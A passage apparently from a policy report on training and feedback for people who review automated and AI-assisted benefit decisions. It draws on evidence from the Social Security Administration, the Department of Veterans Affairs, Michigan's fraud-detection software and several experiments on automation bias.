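According to a later Inspector General's report that Ray and Lubbers also quote, the share of judges' decisions with quality issues fell from 66% in 2010 to 28% in 2013. That report was about judges who decided unusually many cases and granted an unusually large share of them, so the figures may not apply to other judges.

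There was no randomised comparison, and a good deal else changed in these years:

- In 2013 the agency capped the number of cases a judge could decide at 960 a year. The average judge decided about 48 a month, or fewer than 600 a year, so the cap would have slowed down only the fastest judges.
- It gave some judges fewer cases, or none.
- A fraud case involving a judge and a lawyer became public in 2011, and Congress began to watch the judges more closely.
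- Judges knew that the Council had started to check awards.
- Judges became stricter. According to GAO, the average share of claims they granted fell from 70% in 2008 to 55% in 2015.

Any of these could have changed the figures even if nobody learned from a remand. The agency could have found out more by first giving the modules to a randomly chosen half of its 166 hearing offices. People who didn't know which offices had the modules could then have scored a sample of decisions from both halves.

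The Council's own new staff are closer to reviewers of automated decisions, since they check decisions already made, though by human judges. In 2009 the Council began to rework their training. It replaced lectures with group discussions and exercises on case files, and cut classroom time from eight weeks to six. Ray and Lubbers report that the learning curve then shortened from 18 months to about five, but they don't explain how the Council measured it. If it measured how soon new staff reached a normal workload, they may have become faster without getting better at finding errors.

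### Judges still disagreed

If feedback had given judges a shared understanding of the rules, it should have mattered less which judge heard a case. GAO used a statistical model of 3.3 million decisions from fiscal years 2007 to 2015 to estimate how often different judges would grant a typical claim, meaning one that was average in the claimant's age, impairment and other recorded characteristics. A strict judge (at the 5th percentile) would grant 42% of such claims, and a generous one (at the 95th percentile) would grant 88%.

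Hearing offices generally assign cases to judges at random, so the generous judges are unlikely to have had much sicker claimants, although GAO had no measure of how severe each claimant's impairment was. If every claim had one right answer, the strict judge and the generous judge would make at least 46 mistakes between them in deciding the same 100 typical claims, though the gap doesn't show which judges were wrong. Many claims don't have one right answer, so the true number of mistakes is smaller and harder to establish.

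Over the period, the gap narrowed from 50 percentage points to 45. Agency officials partly credited quality reviews and training, but GAO couldn't determine whether the change was statistically significant.

A fall in the number of very generous judges also does not show, by itself, that judges are becoming more consistent. The Inspector General's 2012 report found that the number of judges who granted more than 80% of their claims fell from 259 in fiscal year 2010 to 181 in 2011. But the number who granted 40% or less rose from 65 to 124, even though the total number of judges grew by only 8%. The judges as a group had raised the threshold for an award.

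GAO also criticized the quality reviews themselves. Between 2009 and 2017 the agency added five types of review, which had similar goals and sometimes covered the same cases. They cost at least $23.7 million in 2015 and $11.7 million in 2016, but the agency hadn't systematically evaluated them. In 2016 it paused two of them because it needed the staff to work on the backlog of claims.

Between 2013 and 2015, all four offices that checked judges' decisions found problems with residual functional capacity and the weighing of medical opinions. GAO saw this as a sign of duplication. The findings also suggest that the problems were real, since separate teams kept finding them, and show that the agency still hadn't solved two of its best-known problems at least five years after the Council began coding errors.

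### Software that checks a judge's draft

A judge learns of a mistake from a remand only after the claimant has received the decision. The agency has also developed software, called Insight, that can flag mistakes while the decision is still a draft. Ho, Marcus and Ray explain that a judge or decision writer uploads the text and gets back a list of possible defects. It can detect more than 30 types. Some are simple, such as a citation of a regulation that doesn't exist. Others are contradictions, such as concluding that the claimant can do a certain job after finding a limitation that rules it out. Council staff use the same software when they examine appeals.

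The agency's Insight software checks drafts written by people, the reverse of the arrangement in Nevada. The agency found that cases moved faster and contained fewer errors after it adopted Insight, but Ho, Marcus and Ray say that there was no rigorous evaluation. If careful writers were more likely to upload their drafts, for example, their decisions would have contained fewer errors even without the software. In 2019 the Inspector General recommended that the agency develop ways to measure Insight's effect.

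Insight's feedback is quick and specific, but the software reads only the draft, not the medical file. It could flag a draft which finds that the nurse can stand for two hours and then sends her back to a job that requires six, but it couldn't detect that the draft leaves out her doctor's opinion. A judge who took a clean result to mean that the decision was sound would be making an omission error. The agency could test for this by comparing how many unflagged errors judges catch with and without the software.

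### The examiners who decide most claims

Most claims never reach a judge. In fiscal year 2016 the agency received more than 2.5 million claims, and claimants requested about 698,000 hearings. About 70% of the people who are eventually granted benefits get them from an examiner in a state agency, without a hearing.

Appeals are a poor guide to how well examiners work. The law professor Jerry Mashaw, who wrote a report on quality assurance for the Administrative Conference in the 1970s, called them "mysteriously selective". When nobody appeals, the agency's own quality assurance is the only check. Ho, Marcus and Ray note that Mashaw preferred checking samples to checking everything, partly because an agency that corrects errors one at a time has less reason to look for their causes.

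The Social Security Act requires federal staff to review at least half of examiners' awards of disability insurance before payment and, as far as feasible, to pick the ones most likely to be wrong. It sets no such quota for refusals. Examiners are therefore more likely to hear about a wrongful award than a wrongful refusal. Judges mostly hear about refusals, because their remands come from disappointed claimants. If both learn from this feedback, examiners will become stricter and judges more generous, and decisions at the two levels will diverge.

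Examiners' and judges' decisions already differed widely in the 1990s. GAO's *Social Security Administration* (2004) explains that judges were granting more than half of all appealed claims, and that in 1994 the agency began "process unification," an initiative to make decisions at the two levels more consistent. In 1996 the agency published eight rulings for both examiners and judges, on subjects such as doctors' opinions and residual functional capacity, and trained both groups on them nationwide.

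Nobody seems to have established what the training achieved. In the full title of its 2004 report, ten years after the initiative began, GAO called for "more effort" to assess whether decisions were consistent. A smaller gap between the levels wouldn't have proved much anyway, because a judge can rightly grant a claim that an examiner rightly refused. By the time of the hearing, the claimant may have become sicker, found a lawyer or obtained new medical evidence. The training evidently didn't permanently fix the problems with doctors' opinions and residual functional capacity, since judges were still making errors on both subjects in 2013 to 2015.

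The agency later built the rules into software that state agencies now use. The program takes examiners through the decision tree for each claim, so they are less likely to skip a step. Ray and Lubbers cite preliminary data suggesting that the program made decisions more consistent. Consistency would be useful, but examiners who all follow the same steps can still misjudge how long a claimant can stand.

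### The Administrative Conference's advice and the agency's response

In November 2021, Ray and two academics presented the Administrative Conference with the draft report on quality assurance that also discusses the Board of Veterans' Appeals. The report relies heavily on SSA's experience, so it shouldn't count as independent support for what Ray wrote in 2015. The Conference adopted Recommendation 2021-10 the following month.

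It repeats the draft report's advice to give individual feedback, on good work as well as errors, to adjudicators and the staff who help them. Including the staff makes sense at SSA, where they often write the first draft and a judge may blame them for an error. The Conference also suggests combining several methods of review. An agency might use random samples to estimate how common errors are, pick out cases likely to contain a known problem, have colleagues read each other's drafts and add automated tools. Each method would catch some errors that the others miss, though GAO's findings show that an agency can also end up paying for several versions of the same check. The Conference advises that AI tools may support the judgment of quality staff but should not replace it.

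The Conference is less demanding about evaluation. It says that agencies should periodically assess whether their quality systems achieve their goals, including by asking adjudicators, other staff and the public. Opinions are easy to collect but, like the Swiss psychiatrists' self-reports, can mislead. Ho, Marcus and Ray propose a better test, which is to compare how often courts send back decisions that passed quality review with how often they send back unreviewed ones. Researchers used this kind of test at the Board of Veterans' Appeals. Ho, Marcus and Ray also admit that nobody has rigorously compared different ways of giving feedback.

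SSA has since done part of what GAO asked. In fiscal year 2019 it reviewed a national sample of judges' decisions and compared the results with its other reviews. The results were consistent, so it dropped one review as a duplicate and moved the staff to other work. The office that had run that review now concentrates on examiners' decisions. The agency also adopted a single measure of accuracy for all levels. GAO considers that recommendation implemented, although comparing reviews doesn't show whether any of them made judges more accurate.

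GAO had also asked the agency to publish measures of how accurate and consistent its judges are. In January 2026, agency officials pointed to figures already on its website, which show how many claims each judge grants and how quickly the hearing offices work. GAO replied that these figures don't measure accuracy or consistency and kept the recommendation open.

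## Time, authority and the design of the review task

Ben Green of the University of Michigan doubts that training can make human review a real safeguard, though agencies that provide it assume that reviewers who know the software and the law better will catch more mistakes. For *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on such oversight. He concluded that people can't do what these documents ask of them, and that the documents help agencies defend software they perhaps shouldn't be using.

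### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green's argument begins with evidence that people use algorithms' advice poorly. In many experiments, they reject good recommendations and accept bad ones, so they usually make the result worse when they depart from the algorithm. London police who checked a face-recognition system's matches judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

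Much of this evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A judge can't look up the answer when deciding, and a statistical model often predicts better than a person. Green argues that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one. That may be true, but checking whether a cited rule exists is much easier than writing a ruling. Deciding whether a worker had good cause to quit falls between these two cases, because the reviewer can't look up the answer but can apply the rule to the evidence herself.

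Green then argues that policymakers take effective oversight for granted. Of the 41 documents he reviewed, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 stress human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Some of the documents warn about over-reliance, but none of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, and no policy he found requires an agency to test, before using an algorithm, whether people can oversee it. Newer rules, such as the final AI Act and the American memorandum on federal agencies, pay more attention to training, but neither of these seems to require a test of whether reviewers catch errors, so Green's criticism mostly still applies.

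He finally argues that oversight rules shift blame from the people who chose the software to the people who operate it. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a face-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline.

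The Detroit case shows that leaders can shift blame in this way, but not that oversight rules make them do it more often. Green describes blaming the operator as an old pattern. An agency could make this blame-shifting harder by publishing its reviewers' detection rate. If most reviewers miss a certain kind of error, the agency can't easily blame the one who approved it. Still, Nevada's statement that referees have "full authority and accountability" is the sort of language that worries Green. A referee who signs a ruling containing a false fact generated by software is responsible for that ruling, although she didn't choose the software.

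Green cites research showing that training reduces automation bias but can't eliminate it. This is a weak objection to training, since an agency could reasonably pay for a reduction. He makes a better point about the purpose of reviewers. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing, and upheld one sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that if a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to use it. A benefit agency that wants consistency from its software and flexibility from its reviewers has a similar problem. Its trainers won't know what to teach unless the agency decides when reviewers should depart from the software's draft.

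Green also argues that good reviewers can't justify an algorithm that is unjust even when it is accurate, which is true but isn't an argument against training them. He wants agencies to show that people can oversee a particular algorithm, first in tests with lay people and then with practitioners, and to get public approval before using it, rather than simply remove the reviewers. He lists operator training among the measures that researchers should evaluate, so his position allows for a course that is shown to work.

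### Call workers who overrode wrong scores

Green acknowledges one study, from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many errors. Workers on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them software that scores each family's risk from 1 to 20. If the software predicts a high enough risk that a child will be removed from home, it labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

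A technical fault sometimes made the software read facts about a family as zero, so workers saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the software was introduced.

| What the worker saw | Share investigated |
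| --- | --- |
| Score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | about 30% |
| "Mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label that was wrong | 57% |

The workers had taken the software into account. The share of cases they investigated stayed at about 45% overall, but it rose from 58% to 71% among cases that a correct calculation would label mandatory. They investigated these high-risk families at about the same rate however low the displayed score was.

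Reviewers were much better at noticing risk that the software had missed than at rejecting its false alarms. They overrode the mandatory label 43% of the time when it was wrong, only modestly more often than the 34% rate for all labels. Needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged them from overriding it, and so may the fear of leaving a child in danger.

A score counts as "wrong" here if it differed from what the model would have produced with the right data, though the corrected score could still be wrong about the child. The investigations give some outside support for the workers' judgment. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

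De-Arteaga and colleagues think several conditions helped. The workers had the information from the call, access to the county's records, which still contained the correct facts, and time to read them. They had learned to decide without the software, and they were allowed to disagree with it. These are informed opinions about the cause, based on the researchers' analysis and conversations with county staff, since nobody varied the conditions one at a time.

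The workers may not have noticed any errors. If they formed their own view from the call and the records, their decisions would fit the correct score better than the faulty one. Whether they noticed the errors makes no difference to the families, but it matters for training. A course based on this result would teach reviewers to assess a claim independently, not to spot signs of a malfunction. It is unclear whether staff who join after the software arrives, and never learn to work without it, could do the same.

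### Whom reviewers give the benefit of the doubt

Reviewers with discretion can correct the software, but they may do so more for some people than for others. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this in the Dutch experiments on teachers' contracts, where participants saw a prediction that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. In the second experiment, participants more readily followed a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference.

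The civil servants in the third experiment didn't show this pattern, perhaps because the Dutch benefits scandal had just made officials more alert to discrimination. In Allegheny County, the investigation rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children after the county began using the software. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that differences in following its advice had widened racial gaps.

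So selective use of advice is a risk but not a certainty. An agency can't spot this from its overall detection rate alone. If reviewers catch 70% of wrong refusals for one group and 30% for another of the same size, the overall rate is 50%. To check for a gap, the agency could plant the same error in two invented files that differ only in the claimant's name, and compare how often reviewers catch it in each.

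### Deciding before seeing the advice

If independent judgment protected families in Allegheny County, an agency might protect claimants by making reviewers decide before they see the draft. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested the effect of this order in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), an experiment with 150 people from Spain. Participants read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A supposed AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third.

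Half the participants saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment on a separate screen. The others gave their own judgment first. Everyone rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low.

| Share of participants who were right | AI's rating first | Own judgment first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own judgment, AI wrong | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Confirming or changing the AI's wrong rating | 34.2% | 43.2% |
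| Own judgment in both cases where the AI was right | 63.2% | 35.1% |

Of the 74 people who judged the third case before seeing the wrong rating, 66.2% were right at first, far more than the 34.2% in the other group. After they saw the rating, their accuracy fell to 43.2%, which was not significantly better than the other group's. At least 17 of them changed a right answer to a wrong one.

Only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the AI's answer outright. The published counts imply that nearly half of each group chose "medium", which counted as wrong. A reviewer given a drafted refusal has no middle option, so the experiment can't show whether she would sign it.

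The bottom row of the table shows a drawback of judging first. People who hadn't seen the AI's correct ratings were much less likely to get both cases right. An agency whose software is usually right would therefore do badly if it replaced the draft with the reviewer's first answer. It could instead record that answer and send the case to a second person whenever the two differ. This would at least stop the reviewer from changing her answer to match the draft unnoticed, though the experiment didn't test it. It would also take more time, because the reviewer would have to decide every claim herself.

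Other experiments have given more support to having people answer before they see the automated advice. Agudo and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people chose ingredients to replace in a meal. Those who answered before seeing wrong advice followed it less and performed better, although they still showed some automation bias.

### Showing the evidence but not the verdict

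Software can also help reviewers find evidence without telling them what to conclude. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 AI-written sentences. Another AI searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people recruited online who worked without its help.

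The researchers sampled the checking AI's answer up to 50 times for each sentence and measured its confidence by how often those answers agreed. On the 280 sentences where confidence was lowest, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority answer of several human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human majority answer for those sentences and the AI's answer for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

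They then gave people different kinds of help. Showing the AI's explanation, confidence and verdict led people to rely too much on the AI. Showing only the search results and selected quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this help, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. If nothing else changed, people's accuracy on the 280 sentences must have risen from 71% to about 85%.

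For a benefit claim, the equivalent would be software that finds the doctor's letter and the rule on good cause but doesn't draft a refusal. This seems promising, and it fits what De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect about Allegheny County. They note that if the software had shown the facts behind its scores, workers might have spotted the fault, or might have trusted the display and stopped opening the records. But software that selects evidence can leave something out, so the reviewer would need access to the whole file.

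As people improved with practice, even the search results stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of help made them worse at the task. An agency that trains its reviewers may therefore have to retest the screen afterwards.

Another drawback of sending people only the uncertain cases is that nobody checks the errors the AI was confident about. The AI's accuracy figures imply about 236 errors in total, with roughly 111 among the 280 uncertain sentences and the other 125 among sentences that no person would check. Reviewers would see many more errors per case, which should help with the problem of rare errors, but a claimant would get no review if the software was confident in a wrong refusal.

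### Questions that make reviewers check

A smaller change is to make reviewers answer a question before they continue. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of question with 214 people doing writing tasks, for which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Some participants had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some answered no questions.

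Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, and they didn't add to the mental effort that participants reported. Combining them with "what if" questions seemed to be ineffective or even harmful. Participants nevertheless thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so an agency that chose between the two kinds by asking its staff might pick the worse one.

For the warehouse worker's claim, a question about assumptions might be "What does this draft assume about why she left?" A reviewer who answers "no medical reason" would know to look for medical documents. But the question could easily become a formality if it appeared on every file, and a writing task in an experiment doesn't show how people would answer it for the thousandth time.

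### Minutes per case and the cost of disagreeing

All these checks take time. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure can make people rely too heavily on automated advice. Measurements from benefit offices would be more useful, but neither Nevada's estimate of review times nor the Social Security Administration's cap on caseloads shows how review time affects the number of errors reviewers catch.

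How much training helps depends on how many minutes reviewers have per case. Suppose a full check of a draft and its file takes 30 minutes and a quick read takes five. A quick read catches 10% of errors, while a full check catches 50% before a course on the benefit rules and 70% after it. A reviewer with less than 30 minutes per case fully checks as many randomly chosen files as she can and reads the rest quickly.

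| Average time per case | Files checked fully | Errors caught before the course | Errors caught after it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | 100% | 50% | 70% |
| 20 minutes | 60% | 34% | 46% |
| 10 minutes | 20% | 18% | 22% |

The same course raises the share of errors caught by 20 percentage points when the reviewer has 30 minutes, but by only four when she has ten. An untrained reviewer with 30 minutes catches more than twice as many errors as a trained one with ten. A good reviewer would do better than the table shows by choosing suspicious files for the full check, which a course could teach. But a production target that shortens reviews can still remove most of the course's benefit.

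Incentives can have a similar effect even when there is enough time. Robodebt's targets rewarded volume, and Nevada's referees make extra work for themselves when they disagree with a draft. In the emissions experiment, people flagged less when they had to type in a correction. Agencies have good reasons to ask for an explanation when someone overrides the software, but they could also ask for one in a random sample of approved cases, so that agreeing would not always avoid the extra work.

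A low rate of disagreement may be a sign that reviewers trust the software too much. Agudo and colleagues report that officials in Catalonia disagree only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, software that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. Fewer than two in ten of the prisoners it classes as high risk reoffend. But the 3.2% also covers prisoners classed as lower risk, and the software may be right about most of them.

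### Which failures come from a lack of skill

Training is most likely to help when reviewers have enough time and the right material but don't know what it means, as with the emissions rules. A reviewer who doesn't know that leaving work on medical advice counts as good cause can learn this from a course with practice cases. Practice on known errors can also teach reviewers to open evidence they would otherwise skip.

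It is less clear that more knowledge would have helped the people in Agudo and colleagues' experiment who gave the right answer and then abandoned it, since they had already understood the case. Hiding the system's verdict, or sending disagreements to a second person, seems a better remedy.

Other failures are outside the reviewer's control. If she has 10 minutes for a file that takes 30, she needs a lower caseload target. If the agency shows her only the software's summary, she can't find a letter that the summary leaves out, however well she knows the law. The Polish advisers whose managers prohibited overrides could not have corrected an error even if they had recognised it.

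An agency can test whether reviewers miss errors because they lack training or because of their working conditions by giving comparable groups the same planted errors. One group would work as usual, another would get twice the time, a third would get the complete file, and a fourth could flag errors without having to justify them. A fifth group would get all three changes. If the fifth group still misses 40 of 100 errors, those 40 are the best candidates for training. If it misses only five while the group working as usual misses 60, the agency should change the working conditions before buying more training.

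## Which conditions carry over to AI-driven benefit decisions

An agency that wants to use the research on disability adjudicators to justify training its AI reviewers would have to argue roughly as follows:

1. Somebody can establish which decisions in a sample are wrong.
2. Reviewers can see the evidence that reveals an error.
3. The training covers errors that the software really makes.
4. Reviewers get specific and prompt feedback on their own decisions.
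5. Reviewers have the time and the power to act on what they find.
6. Therefore, training and feedback will help reviewers catch more of the AI's errors.

If one of the five premises is false, training might still help, but the disability research gives little reason to expect it. Even if all five are true, the findings may not carry over, because the Dutch and Swiss physicians formed their own view of each claimant, while a reviewer often starts from the software's answer. Reviewers may even give up a correct view of their own, as some participants did in Agudo and colleagues' experiment on criminal cases. So the agency also needs evidence from people who check software's decisions.

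### Law students checking default judgments

If a company sues someone over an unpaid debt and the person never responds, a court can issue a default judgment, ruling for the company without hearing the other side. In these cases, court staff have to find any defects in the company's papers themselves. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County gets up to 30,000 requests for default judgments a year, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each.

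*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 judgments that the court had granted. The audit found that 4% had a defect that should have ruled out judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. In 10%, the company should have received less money, and in 32%, it should have had to correct its papers first.

They then built an assistant that uses a language model to check seven legal requirements. For each one, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", gives a reason, and links to the supporting lines in the file. Sixty-six law students reviewed cases with a limit of ten minutes each, and a randomly chosen group saw the assistant's recommendations. Everyone had first taken the same 80-minute course, with real examples and practice reviews, so the experiment measured the effect of the assistant, not of the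 training.

Averaged across requirements, students with the assistant judged correctly 5.3 percentage points more often and took 26% less time. The table shows their results for each kind of defect, with counts calculated from the published rates.

| What the defect required | Caught without AI | Caught with AI | False alarms without AI | False alarms with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rejecting the request | 8 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 18% | 9% |
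| Reducing the sum | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 7% | 9% |
| Amending the complaint | 38 of 44 | 39 of 44 | 31% | 18% |

Sensitivity seems to have improved in all three rows. On these figures, d′ rises from about 1.5 to 2.3 in the first row, from 1.8 to 2.9 in the second and from 1.6 to 2.1 in the third. But in the first and third rows, the number of defects caught differs by only one, so most of the improvement there comes from fewer false alarms. Also, after ten minutes the website marked any requirement a student hadn't finished as satisfied. Students without the assistant were slower, so they may have missed some defects because they ran out of time.

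The assistant's published accuracy implies that it was wrong about roughly 100 of 1,400 requirements. Students who saw its recommendations caught more than half of these mistakes and followed the rest. They followed some wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly, which suggests automation bias. This affected only a few cases per requirement, and the gains from correct recommendations outweighed it.

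The task suited the assistant. The students had a checklist of what the law required the company to prove, so missing evidence counted as a defect. They could also check a quoted date faster than find it in a file of about 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong recommendations, while evidence that people could verify reduced that reliance. A drafted benefit refusal is closer to a free-form explanation than to verifiable evidence.

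In a random sample of 92 requests to the court, six had a defect that ruled out judgment, but the court rejected none on these grounds. The students without AI did far better despite being new to the work, rejecting eight of 11 such requests. Their training might explain part of this, but they also had a checklist and more than twice as much time. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court, which could show whether staff keep checking after months of mostly good advice.

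### Fraud accusations in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse people of fraud from October 2013 to August 2015. Some accusations came from the software alone, while others went on to an investigator. The state later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, with the results given in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

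| Who made the finding | Findings re-examined | Reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

(An earlier review of more than 20,000 software-only cases had put the error rate at 93%, according to the Associated Press (2017).)

The two groups of cases may have differed from the start, so the investigators may not be the reason one group had half the error rate of the other. The state also re-examined only findings that ended in a penalty, so the table leaves out every false accusation that an investigator stopped.

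The published figures are consistent with investigators stopping most of the software's false accusations or none of them. Suppose the software sent them 100 accusations, 85 of them false, and they confirmed all 15 true ones. For 44% of the confirmed accusations to be false, they must have let about 12 false ones through and stopped 73, a detection rate of 86%. But if the software referred only its stronger cases, and 44% of those were false to begin with, the investigators may have stopped none. The figures do show that people let through about 9,900 fraud findings that the state later reversed.

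Many of these reversals had the same cause. Partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that the agency had reversed 6,872 findings with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had originally averaged wages over the quarter. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits. Averaged over the quarter's 13 weeks, her wages come to $500 a week, so she appears to have been working while she claimed.

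An investigator who asked the employer for weekly wages could have caught the mistake, and a trainer could teach that step in a few minutes. But the agency could also have stopped the software from averaging wages, which would have protected the people whose cases never reached an investigator.

Averaging doesn't account for every reversal. The state says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to commit fraud. An investigator therefore had to judge what the claimant intended, which is much harder to teach than reading a wage record. The agency says that since August 2015 only trained staff have decided whether a claimant committed fraud. That change combined training with the end of automated findings, so even a lower error rate afterwards wouldn't show how much the training contributed.

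### Overrides at the Department of Veterans Affairs

VA staff who rate disabilities use software that warns them of conflicts and suggests ratings and dates. They are adjudicators because they decide the claim, but they also act as reviewers when they accept or override the software's output. The software follows fixed rules and is not AI.

According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026), staff overrode about 50,800 warnings and suggested results from April to September 2024. From a sample of 244, the auditors estimated that about 5,200 of the overrides were unwarranted. So staff were right to override about nine times out of ten, though they justified another 4,700 overrides poorly.

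Staff did much worse with one kind of warning, which the program shows when the rules limit a new medical examination of a veteran. They overrode this warning about 660 times, and about 480 of those overrides were unwarranted. In one case, a veteran should have moved from a temporary 100% rating to a 10% rating, but the staff member kept the higher rating and ordered another examination. This led to an overpayment of about $16,000.

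These figures can't be used to calculate a detection rate or even an override rate, because the auditors looked only at overrides. They can't tell how many warnings staff obeyed or how many wrong suggestions staff accepted.

The feedback on overrides had stopped years earlier. From January 2018, quality teams had to check overrides and tell staff about unwarranted ones. VA dropped the procedure in February 2019 and removed the requirement in July 2020. It had found that the data took a long time to sort and that most overrides were correct. Some staff told the auditors they believed their overrides were accurate because they had heard no criticism.

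The VA Office of Inspector General blames the unwarranted overrides on the lack of regular reviews and guidance. That is plausible, but the auditors didn't compare error rates before and after the reviews stopped. VA has agreed to bring back individual feedback. If it started with a random half of its offices, it could test whether feedback reduces unwarranted overrides.

VA would also need to settle what counts as a mistake. The auditors judged all 24 sampled overrides of the disability rating calculator to be warranted. VA's own check in fiscal year 2025, which concentrated on the same calculator, found that only about 64% of overrides were accurate. If both checks had used similar cases and the same standard, the auditors would have been extremely unlikely to find all 24 warranted. Staff could therefore get contradictory feedback depending on who checked their work.

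It is also unclear how much VA's existing courses achieve. In 2021, the GAO reported shortfalls in how the department managed training for claims staff, including in how it assessed the results. Four of the GAO's ten recommendations were still open in October 2025, and it mentioned gaps in this area again when it testified on AI in July 2026.

So far, VA uses AI in disability claims mainly to search files and fill in memos about toxic exposure. A senior official told Congress that a trained employee decides every disability claim, according to U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs*. VA had also planned a tool that would propose a rating for staff to approve, but The War Horse reports that the project is "paused indefinitely". If VA revives it, the staff's job will be much more like that of Nevada's referees.

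### The same fault in thousands of decisions

VA uses software to grant some death benefits without a reviewer. These benefits go to survivors of veterans who died because of their service. Since May 2020, the software has read scanned documents, applied fixed rules, granted claims and written to the survivors. Claims it can't grant go to staff.

The software granted about 8,100 claims from September 2023 to August 2024. Nearly all of the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural defect, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026). Most decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, even when the software may have relied on other documents. The evidence usually supported the award, but at least 2% of the decisions led to improper payments, totaling at least $2.7 million.

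A quality team can find this kind of fault easily. The auditors examined 160 decisions, but a fault in nearly every decision would show up in the first one or two. Even if software makes a mistake in only 4% of decisions, a random sample of 100 has a 98% chance of including at least one example. The agency can then search for other affected cases and repair the software. At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, by contrast, a memorandum to one judge could correct only the draft it was about, unless the judge applied the lesson to other cases.

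Reviewers may find the same fault harder to see. If every letter lists only the death certificate, that looks normal to reviewers. The fault can also be in a tool that staff use to check their own work. The Dayton Daily News' *VA’s disability calculator produced wrong results, costing some vets thousands of dollars* describes a VA calculator that set payments too low for certain complex conditions. Every employee who trusted it in such a case would have made the same mistake.

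Reporting a fault doesn't guarantee that it gets fixed. A VA analyst reported the incomplete evidence lists in April 2020, around the time automation began. VA closed the report that month without changing the software because it judged that the decision and the letter together listed enough. The auditors found similar defects in decisions from September and October 2025.

VA's quality reviewers were unlikely to report letters that lacked legally required information, because their checklist for automated decisions didn't cover it. That checklist mostly covered whether the software had worked as intended and whether the award was correct, while the checklist for decisions by staff was more thorough. Training reviewers to follow the automation checklist more carefully would not have helped.

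An agency can also lower its error count by changing the rules. At least 7,900 of the automated decisions lacked the long explanation that VA's manual required. After the auditors pointed this out in March 2025, VA dropped the requirement for all survivor benefits. This may have been sensible, since the auditors agree that a short explanation is often enough. But a quality team that compared scores before and after the change would see an improvement even though neither the software nor its reviewers had got better.

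### When the software changes

In tests, Nevada's appeals software cited the wrong law and missed documents, but DETR's director said both faults were gone before launch. If he is right, a course based on those tests would have taught referees to look for faults that no longer existed. Reviewers can also become too relaxed after an update, because they hear that the developers have fixed the old faults and don't yet know about the new ones.

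Software updates also make detection harder to measure. In the earlier example, 100 seeded cases a year gave a margin of error of about 10 percentage points for one reviewer. If the software changes every three months, only 25 of those cases fall under each version, and the margin doubles to about 20 points. If the agency instead pooled results from 20 reviewers, it would have 500 seeded cases per version and a margin of about four points for the whole office.

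An agency can make software decide old cases again more easily than it can a human adjudicator. Before each update, the agency could run a few hundred closed cases through the old and new versions and have experienced staff examine every difference. This would show which errors the update had fixed and which it had introduced. The comparison would miss errors that both versions made, so staff would also need to check some cases where the versions agreed.

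Nevada's plans create a further risk. Nevada DETR wrote in its award entry that referees' decisions and feedback would help refine the AI, and it has now rolled out the tool, according to *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent. If a referee signs a draft with a mistake in it, the developers could treat the mistake as a correct answer.

The entry also recommends the tool for introducing new staff to the job. This could save time, but new referees, unlike the call workers in Allegheny County, might never learn to decide without software. The entry doesn't describe any training in reviewing the drafts or say how often referees override them.

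### Evidence that the reviewer never sees

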